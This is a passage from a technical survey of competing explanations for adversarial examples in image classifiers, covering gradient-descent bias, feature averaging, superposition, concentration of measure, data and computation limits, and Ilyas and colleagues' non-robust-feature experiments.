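The general theorem covers networks of any width, provided the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and neither label is rare. An attacker can then change the network's classification of every training example with a single perturbation, subtracting it from the positive examples and adding it to the negative ones. This perturbation is proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. With m examples in d dimensions, its length is of order √(d/m), while a network exists that withstands perturbations of order √d.

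The theorem covers only the training examples themselves, and for random inputs it allows only about √d/log d of them. Vardi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the limit on their number comes from the proof technique. They trained networks on as many as d^1.5 random inputs, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d still flipped the classification of all the examples with the smallest margins, which made up at least 92% of the data. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

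Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limits for data that fall into well-separated clusters. The training set can be arbitrarily large, and the result applies to new examples. The implicit bias of gradient descent prevents overfitting, so the trained network classifies new data well however many surplus weights it has. But the same bias leaves the network open to perturbations much shorter than √d, even though there is a network that withstands perturbations of order √d.

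The perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so it works against every network trained this way. This gives a second explanation of why attacks transfer between models. Here the clusters are far apart and a robust classifier is possible, but two networks share a weakness because the same training procedure combined the same reliable patterns badly. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute transfer to fragile patterns in the data.

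### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, worked out what this bad combination is. Their data come from k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μ_k all have length √d and are perpendicular to one another. Each example is the centre of a randomly chosen cluster with normally distributed noise of variance 1 added to each coordinate, and it takes that cluster's label.

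A robust network for these data gives each cluster its own neuron, with a threshold that keeps the neuron silent on inputs from other clusters. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network finds something else. The weights of every positive neuron converge to a multiple of the sum of all the positive centres, and those of every negative neuron to the same multiple of the sum of the negative centres. The network as a whole then behaves approximately like

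max(0, Σ₊ μⱼ·x) − max(0, Σ₋ μⱼ·x),

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ run over the positive and negative clusters. Two classes give training little reason to separate the clusters further, because this function already classifies almost every clean example correctly.

Its weakness is that an attacker can shift the input along the directions of all the centres at once. Suppose there are ten clusters, five in each class, in d = 3,072 dimensions, and the output is divided by d so that it equals 1 at a positive centre. Subtracting t times every positive centre and adding t times every negative centre lowers the output to 1 − 10t, which reaches zero at t = 0.1. This perturbation has length 0.1 × √10 × √3,072, or about 17.5. The centres are 78 apart, so a classifier with its boundary halfway between them could withstand a change of up to about 39.

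In general, the attack must have a length of about √(d/k), so the network becomes more fragile as it lumps more clusters together. With 100 clusters in the same space, the attack length falls to 5.5, while the distance between centres stays at 78.

Finer labels solve the problem in this model. If the network has to predict which of the k clusters an example came from, gradient descent gives each neuron a single cluster centre, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. Li and colleagues also construct a network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is as fragile as the averaging one, so finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. The result also depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which this time favours the robust network.

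They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. ResNet18 networks trained on the ten original labels, and then used to choose between the two groups, were more robust to ℓ2 attacks than networks trained on the two merged labels. On MNIST, networks trained on individual digits were also more robust than networks trained only on whether a digit was odd or even.

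This can only be part of the explanation for real networks. Ordinary CIFAR-10 models train on all ten labels and still lose nearly all their accuracy under adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255. They might still average features within a class, for example over breeds of dog or parts of an animal. Li and colleagues conjecture that a network may combine many local, meaningful features into one that is predictive but non-robust. On that view, training creates some of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues attribute to the data.

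The proof also requires far more input dimensions than real images have. It assumes d grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, which suggests billions of dimensions for ten clusters. It also covers training only the first of the network's two layers. Li and colleagues say these conditions may be stricter than necessary, and in their synthetic experiment averaging appeared with ten clusters and just 3,072 dimensions.

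### Simplicity bias

An average of cluster centres is simpler than a separate detector for each cluster, and other experiments suggest that training favours simple patterns in general. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. With the simplest kind of feature, a single threshold separates the classes. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands along an axis, so the classifier needs several pieces.

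The experimenters trained networks on data with one simple feature and several complex ones, each sufficient to predict the label. To find out which features a network used, they randomised either the simple feature or all the complex ones and measured how well the network ranked the two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The score was 0.5 when the simple feature was randomised and 1.0 when the complex ones were. The networks had ignored every complex feature, and adding more of them did not change this. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way.

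If the simple feature is fragile and a complex one is robust, a network trained this way relies on the fragile one and has no other feature to fall back on when an attacker reverses it. The linear SVM that Tsipras and colleagues analysed instead spread its weight over thousands of weak features. The two results are compatible because those features were all equally simple and none of them predicted the label well on its own.

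Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets, such as MNIST digits joined to CIFAR-10 images, because features are hard to define in natural data. They define simplicity bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. It is less clear how strongly the bias affects deep networks trained on ordinary photographs, since a photograph rarely contains one simple pattern that fully determines the label.

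### Superposition and interference

Gorton and Lewis look for the cause in the way a network represents what it has learned. Researchers in interpretability, who study the internal workings of networks, often describe a layer's activations h as a sum of feature directions, h = Σ aᵢfᵢ, where aᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. In superposition, the network represents more features than that, so some directions overlap. If every direction has length 1, the reading for feature j is

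fⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fⱼ·fᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. An ordinary input activates few features, so the interference is small, and the network can learn a negative bias that suppresses it. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing their signs so that all the interference shifts the reading in one direction.

Suppose a layer represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. The overlaps between features cannot all be smaller than about 0.2. If they are all this size and an attacker changes 99 of the features by 0.05 each, each change shifts the reading of the remaining feature by only 0.01. If the shifts all have the same sign, they add up to 0.99, about the same as if that feature were present with strength 1. With random signs, the total would typically be about 0.1. The arithmetic is the same as for a linear classifier, with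 overlaps in place of weights. Gorton and Lewis add that in a deep network the false readings pass to the next layer, where the attacker can exploit interference again.

Gorton and Lewis's toy network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct the original 100. When most features are zero on a typical input, they are seldom active together, and the network learns to represent more of them. To vary the amount of superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. They then attacked each network with perturbations whose ℓ2 length was limited to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs.

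Gorton and Lewis also tested whether making networks more robust changes their superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the average interference between features was about half as high in the robust networks as in the non-robust ones. The robust networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest, so Gorton and Lewis infer that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount.

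*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* interprets this second result differently. Adversarial training removed the 70 non-robust features from its toy network, so the network had fewer features to represent and needed less superposition. The fall in interference could therefore be a by-product of discarding fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues' explanation would suggest, rather than the reason the network became robust.

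However, the experiment's design made this outcome likely. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* sets the feature amplitudes by hand, at 6.0 for the 30 robust features and 0.2 for the others. When each feature is present a fifth of the time, the attacker's budget is about 1.3, more than six times the largest value a non-robust feature can take. An attacker can overwrite such a feature completely, so the network gains little by representing it. The result also covers a narrow range of sparsity, and the task is reconstruction, so there are no classes to confuse.

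The evidence from real networks covers only how superposition changes with robustness. Gorton and Lewis took ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5 and fitted sparse autoencoders to their activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a much larger set. At any given number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness.

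They also write that they can think of nothing else that would lower the reconstruction error. But adversarial training might make activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features interfere.

Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the fast gradient sign method. The rise under PGD fits the idea that attacks exploit interference, but an autoencoder might activate extra features on any sufficiently unusual input.

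Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition directly by forcing a classifier's information through a narrow layer. In small linear networks, the perturbations that PGD found matched those calculated from the feature directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best ℓ2 attack on any linear network follows the gradient, and PGD should find that attack with or without superposition.

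Stevinson and colleagues' transfer result is more informative about superposition. As different networks' features became more similarly arranged, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, with a narrow layer added before the output. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis go further, taking seriously the possibility that it is the primary cause.

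### Neurons with one job

The idea of superposition became popular partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, including himself, had misread this evidence. He attributed the confusing neurons in the image network InceptionV1 to architectural problems and weak tools. With later architectural improvements and no change in size or training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

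Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He presents all this as a working hypothesis. Other work on language models supports it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of a fellowship at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Lewis, who co-wrote the superposition paper, also co-wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay.

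These findings do not rule out interference, because neurons that each have one job can still have overlapping outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron in a language model multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to a set of values that all layers share. If there are more neurons than shared values, the neurons' vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Image classifiers have a similar bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 values. Gorton and Lewis's autoencoder experiments also used the outputs of whole stages of the network, not single neurons inside them.

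Behaviour on ordinary inputs is also a poor guide to the worst case. These studies mostly examine ordinary inputs, where the superposition account already assumes that interference is small. The number of neurons active together matters too, because interference adds up across them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

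Cammarata's results on image networks are harder to reconcile with the superposition account. He trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated concepts. For example, a smaller network might have one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for particular kinds. The toy networks of Gorton and Lewis do represent unrelated features in too few dimensions, because their task rewards them for reconstructing every feature separately. A real classifier may be able to merge or drop distinctions that its labels do not require.

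This weakens the case for superposition as the primary cause of adversarial examples, though not the mathematical point that overlapping features can be attacked together. The improved InceptionV1 would allow a fairly direct test. If packing unrelated features together made the original network fragile, the improved version should be much harder to attack at the same clean accuracy.

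## The case that dimension, data or computation is at fault

If the fault lies with networks or gradient descent, a better architecture or training method could correct it. Other researchers suspect that robustness is impossible, or that it costs more data or computation than anyone has. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable:

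- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
- The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

### Concentration of measure

Arguments that robustness is impossible start from concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional space. A region that contains even a small share of the inputs can be close to most of the other inputs.

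Suppose an input has d coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a classifier's errors are exactly the inputs with x₁ > 2.33, which make up 1% of the distribution. Half of all inputs have x₁ > 0 and so lie within 2.33 of an error. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other set of errors with the same total probability has a larger median distance from an input to the nearest error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) states the general result that if the error rate μ is below one half, this median distance is at most −Φ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

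This limit does not depend on d, but the typical length of an input is √d. In three dimensions that is about 1.7, so an error 2.33 away is not close. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 55, so a change of about 4% of that length is enough to reach an error. Making the classifier more accurate helps little, since the limit rises only to 4.75 at one error in a million and 6.0 at one in a billion. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, a 2019 paper, describes a similar result for inputs made of n bits, where an attacker who flips on the order of √n bits can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%.

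Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for this effect in networks trained to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. But PGD, restricted to the inner sphere, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They proved that if a classifier errs on one in ten million points, the average distance from a point to the nearest error cannot be much above 0.23. Three architectures came close to this limit.

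This result makes robustness depend on extreme accuracy, but robustness is still possible. Bubeck and colleagues point out that a classifier measuring only the length of the input solves the task robustly, so the failure lies in training. In one experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started a simpler network from weights that classified every point correctly. Further training lowered its average test loss but worsened its worst-case performance, and within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

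### Limits on every classifier

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates results like this one, which assume some ordinary test error, from limits that the geometry of the problem imposes on every classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a limit of the second type for images whose values lie between 0 and 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space of possible images. With probability at least

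1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

a random image from that class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image that the classifier puts in another class. U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere, and it equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images. In that case ε = 1 is enough for 99.97% of the images.

Natural images are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If every second colour value in a CIFAR-10 image always lay within 0.05 of its neighbour, U would be at least 10¹⁵³⁶. The formula gives no guarantee once U exceeds about two billion at ε = 1.74, which is the ℓ2 length of an 8/255 change to every value. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker still against ℓ∞ attacks.

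Shafahi and colleagues also show that adding dimensions does not by itself make classifiers easier to evade. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions. The smallest ℓ2 change that can defeat every classifier doubles, but so does the ℓ2 length of the image, so the task is exactly as hard as before. MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions were also much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 images with 3,072. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 images being more complex and less concentrated around simple patterns.

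In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that a smooth function g generates each image from d independent normal variables, much as image-generating networks do. They do not assume that images are evenly spread. If g never stretches distances by more than a factor L, and no class makes up more than half the data, at least 83% of images lie within 2L of one that the classifier labels differently. With suitable scaling, a typical image has length about √d, so 2L is a small change when d is large and L is small.

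One estimate for CIFAR-10 is that changing an image by 10% of its length as a vector is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. In practice, changes of about 0.02% fooled a standard network on a quarter of the images, and changes of about 0.2% did the same to an adversarially trained network. Even the adversarially trained network was fooled by changes 50 times smaller than the estimated limit, so the limit can't explain its fragility.

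Both theorems also count any change in the classifier's answer, even when the true class changes too, so they apply to a perfect classifier and to people. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, object that such an argument does not account for adversarial examples, which fool classifiers but which people still recognise easily. Fawzi and colleagues accept the implication for people and infer that, if human vision is robust, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many variables.

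MNIST provides more direct evidence that these limits do not apply to real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covers 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the set is 6.59. This is possible because the digits vary much more in some directions than in others. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3, so the network could become much more robust without becoming more accurate. Zhao also judges that the sphere result is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

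Concentration does apply exactly to noisy copies of a single photograph, because the experimenter chooses the noise. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each value, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. Ford and colleagues found that the adversarial examples of several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were roughly as close as those of a linear classifier with the same error rate in noise. This doesn't explain why the networks make those errors, since people cope with such noise much better.

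### Too few examples

Schmidt and colleagues accept that a robust classifier may exist and ask how many examples it takes to find it. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and the input is yθ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The unknown vector θ has length √d, and σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). Multiplying a single example by its label then gives the weights of a linear classifier with at most 1% error.

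Suppose d = 10,000 and σ = 5, with every coordinate of θ equal to +1 or −1. The weights learned from one example are θ plus noise. On new inputs, the noise largely cancels, leaving an average margin of about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. But an ℓ∞ attacker lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The noise doesn't cancel in that sum, which is about 40,700, so an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the average margin to about −10,300 and reverses nearly every answer.

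Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The absolute weights then add up to about 11,700, the average margin under attack is about 4,200, and the classifier labels almost every attacked example correctly. In general, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d, while one example is enough for accuracy.

A better algorithm cannot close this gap. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half if the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. The attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the training examples, subtracts it from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. This removes everything that could be learned from the examples about the difference between the classes. When examples are few and noisy, the best estimate is small in every coordinate, so the perturbation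 fits within the attacker's budget. The same perturbation defeats every algorithm trained on those examples, which is another reason attacks might transfer.

The gap between the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy and for robustness depends heavily on the type of data. If each coordinate can only be +1 or −1, a classifier can round every value to the nearer of the two and undo any ℓ∞ attack with ε below 1. One training example is then enough for robustness, as it is for ordinary accuracy. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding-like layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed for robustness. The same approach made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

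CIFAR-10 seems to have too few examples for learning robustness. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network that fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%. Its accuracy on unmodified test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was specific to robustness.

Bubeck and colleagues nevertheless argue that data is not the main obstacle. If a robust classifier exists among N candidates, a learner can test all of them on the training examples and discard the ones that fail under attack. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of N, as in ordinary learning. The model of Schmidt and colleagues has essentially 2^d candidates, so on the order of d examples are enough. Similar reasoning applies to images produced by a neural network, where the number of examples needed grows roughly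 with the number of weights times the number of layers.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show what happens when there are far more candidates. Their "No Free Robustness" theorem states that for any number of training examples n, there is a family of classification problems with three properties:

- Every problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
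- A simple algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy.
- Every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

In each problem, all but one of the d coordinates are random signs, and an arbitrary rule φ assigns a label to each combination of signs. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. A classifier can read the label from this coordinate, but an attacker can set it to zero. The learner must then know φ to recover the label, and examples reveal φ only for the combinations they contain. For n = 50,000 training examples, the proof uses 23 coordinates, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and the learner can only guess the labels of the rest.

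The theorem doesn't contradict Bubeck and colleagues, because there are 2^(2^(d−1)) possible rules, so even the logarithm of their number grows exponentially with d. The disagreement is about whether natural images are more like this lookup table or like a problem with a manageable number of candidate rules. An arbitrary rule seems a poor model of what makes a picture a frog, since people recognise frogs in combinations of shape and lighting they have never seen.

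Prach and Lampert found a similar division of features in CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 components left only about 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. The first 16 components contain about 72% of the variance, but a standard network using only those reached about 43%. Some of the information that generalises best is therefore in directions along which images vary so little that a small perturbation can overwrite it. In the same study, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy, the share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer, by about five percentage points.

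### Too much computation

Testing every candidate may need few examples, but it can take exponentially long. Bubeck and colleagues proved a version of this for a task they constructed. Their proof covers algorithms in the statistical query model, which learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples. The algorithm chooses a function of the input and label and receives its average value to within some error. Most known learning methods, including stochastic gradient descent, fit this model.

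The inputs in the task look like Gaussian noise in d dimensions, except within a hidden subspace of far fewer dimensions. Along each direction in that subspace, the values cluster around narrow peaks, and the peaks of one class fall between those of the other. A learner who knows the subspace can tell the classes apart robustly, because the small gaps between peaks add up across the subspace's directions. But the distribution formed by the peaks shares many of the Gaussian's moments (its mean, variance and similar averages). A query therefore reveals nothing unusual unless it matches the hidden subspace, and there are exponentially many subspaces to try.

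Bubeck and colleagues then add one more coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. This makes accurate classification trivial, even for a linear classifier. An attacker with a budget above ρ can erase the extra coordinate, so the learner has to find the subspace. About d examples contain enough information to find it, but a statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are extremely precise.

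The theorem shows that a task can be easy to learn accurately and possible to learn robustly from modest data, yet infeasible to learn robustly with this class of algorithms. We can infer little from it about photographs, because nobody has reason to think that cats and dogs differ in a hidden subspace with matched moments. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important question they leave open is whether robust learning is also hard for natural distributions. Their robust classifier also withstands only changes that are tiny compared with the norm of the inputs, though the perturbations usually allowed for images are tiny by that measure too.

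The result covers only statistical-query algorithms, but this is a smaller weakness. Nearest-neighbour classification, for example, is not a statistical-query algorithm, but Bubeck and colleagues expect it to need exponentially many examples on this task. They know of very few problems that are exponentially hard for statistical-query algorithms but easy for others, and all of those involve solving linear equations over finite fields.

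Computation could still be an obstacle even though networks succeed on the CIFAR-10 training set. A network can memorise training images robustly without finding the rule that works on new ones, and finding that rule is the hard part of this task.

This task and the one in Prach and Lampert's proof both pair a fragile feature that reveals the label with a robust rule that is hard to find. ERM relies on the fragile feature in both, as the account based on non-robust features predicts. The results on data and computation add a reason why penalising that feature might not be enough to produce a robust classifier.

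### Models that are too small

Even with enough data and time, the chosen family of models may contain no suitable classifier. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate the size of a model to its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. A model with p adjustable parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise allows must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

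√(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Fitting the examples at all takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The proof again uses concentration of measure. On high-dimensional data of the assumed kind, a function with Lipschitz constant L is almost constant, so it rarely takes two clearly different values. The chance that a given function fits n random labels is about exp(−nd/L²). For a family of N functions to contain one that fits, log N must be at least about nd/L². For a model with p parameters, log N is roughly p.

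For n = 50,000 examples in d = 3,072 dimensions, nd is about 154 million. The Lipschitz constant of a model with only 50,000 parameters would have to be at least about 55. If the inputs have length around 1, changing some input by 0.02 could then move the output from +1 to below zero.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real experiments but call the comparison "highly speculative". Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so d should be their effective dimension, which nobody can measure well. For MNIST, they estimate that robustness takes 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by Mądry's group, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

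The law does not apply if the labels contain no noise or if training stops before the model fits that noise. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption about the data distribution and obtain a weaker bound of about √(n/p) for any bounded data. They also show that no model, however large, can fit the data smoothly if the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extends the law to common classification losses.

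A large model is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Under the law, a large network can be smooth, but standard training does not particularly favour smooth solutions. The widest networks that Vardi and colleagues trained, for example, were about as fragile as the narrowest.

### When low adversarial training error does not generalise

In ordinary learning, minimising training error is guaranteed to work if the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this guarantee fails for robust learning, even when the VC dimension is 1 and the family contains a perfectly robust classifier.

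The counterexample uses 3m inputs with the label +1, far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier in the family outputs −1 at a single point in each of m perturbation sets, and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. The data come from 2m of the inputs, and one classifier outputs +1 throughout the perturbation sets of all 2m.

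A learner that sees only m examples can choose a classifier with no flaws near them, so its adversarial training error is zero. But the classifier still has m flaws elsewhere, and the learner cannot tell which other inputs will occur in the data. Montasser and colleagues show that, for some data distribution, the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. By combining such families of classifiers for every m, they obtain a single family for which no fixed number of examples is enough. This is consistent with the logarithmic bound of Bubeck and colleagues, because the logarithm of the number of classifiers grows in proportion to m.

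The failure affects every "proper" learner, meaning one that must choose a classifier from the family. An improper learner could answer +1 everywhere, which is perfectly robust here, but the family doesn't include that classifier. Montasser and colleagues prove that some improper learner works whenever the VC dimension is finite, although it may need a number of examples exponential in that dimension.

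A neural network's scores change continuously, so any clear error extends over a small region, and flaws at single isolated points are unrealistic. The counterexample therefore doesn't establish that adversarial training fails on images for this reason. The gap between training and test robustness on CIFAR-10 could come from a poor learning rule, but we would also expect it if 50,000 images were too few.

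## Experiments that test the competing explanations

An attack may succeed because the perturbation adds a faint pattern that really does predict the wrong class, in ordinary images as well as attacked ones. It may instead exploit a fault in one particular network, such as a quirk caused by overfitting or by its random initial weights. The network makes the same mistake in both cases, so its robust accuracy can't show which explanation is right.

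Another way to test the explanations, besides checking whether an attack transfers to other networks, is to see what those networks can learn from it. Suppose an attack makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a frog. A second network should be able to learn something about frogs from the altered picture if the perturbation contains a real sign of frogs, but nothing if it merely exploits a fault. Ilyas and colleagues tested what networks can learn from three altered versions of CIFAR-10, one without the fragile features and two with deliberately wrong labels.

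### Removing the fragile features

If fragile features in the data cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list such features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a filter. They built a "robustified" training set in four steps:

1. Take a training image x and record the activations in the robust network's last layer before the output. These are the features that the robust network uses to classify x.
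2. Pick a second training image at random.
3. Adjust the second image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its activations as close as possible to those of x.
4. Add the result to the new training set with x's label.

The second image has no connection with x's label, so whatever remains of it should be useless for prediction. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. They then trained new networks on both sets and tested them on the normal test images, with and without ℓ2 attacks:

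| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The first three networks differ mainly in their training images, so the images must account for the difference in robustness. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this refutes any claim that gradient descent or a particular architecture makes networks fragile regardless of the data. But at ε = 0.5, training on the robustified images produced less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training did, so other causes could also contribute substantially.

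### Learning from wrong labels

For the other two sets, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, used PGD to alter the image so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would predict that class, and labelled the altered image with it. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, or about 2 of the 255 brightness levels per value if the attack spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values. The images look unchanged to a person, so the labels look wrong.

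- In the random-label set, chance decides the target, so the visible content should say nothing about the label.
- In the shifted-label set, the target is always the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so every deer becomes a "dog" and every dog a "frog". The visible content predicts these labels perfectly, but a network that relies on it will get every normal test image wrong.

New networks trained on these sets classified 63.3% and 43.7% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6%.

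The shifted-label result is the more surprising one. Every training picture labelled "dog" showed a deer, yet the network later recognised many real dogs. Only the perturbations connected the deer pictures with dogs. Both the perturbations and the visible content predicted the training labels, but the network gave the shifted label to just 16.2% of the test images, so it relied more on the perturbations. When Ilyas and colleagues instead built the perturbations by attacking an adversarially trained network, the new network relied more on the visible content, giving the true label to 5.8% of the test images and the shifted label to 65.5%.

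These results rule out the idea that ordinary attacks exploit only faults. A network that had learned only the quirks of another network, a ResNet-50, could not have recognised dogs. Overfitting can't be the complete explanation either, because a chance pattern in 50,000 training images doesn't help on new ones. The networks also reached 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set.

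Other groups have reproduced the effect, although its size varies. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports 46.8% and 21.9%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extends the random-label experiment to five medical datasets. Average accuracy over classes was 59.2% on a set of tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on a pneumonia task, where guessing gives 50%.

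### Leakage and distillation

A random-label set may still contain robust features that help predict the label. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can shift by 0.1. After the attack, half the pictures labelled "cat" are cats with a value of about 1.1, and half are dogs with a value of about −0.9. The average is 0.1, so the feature now weakly predicts the label, and a network that learns it will classify normal cats and dogs correctly. If the labels are instead swapped consistently, every picture labelled "cat" is a dog with a value of −0.9, and a network that learns the feature will misclassify normal cats and dogs.

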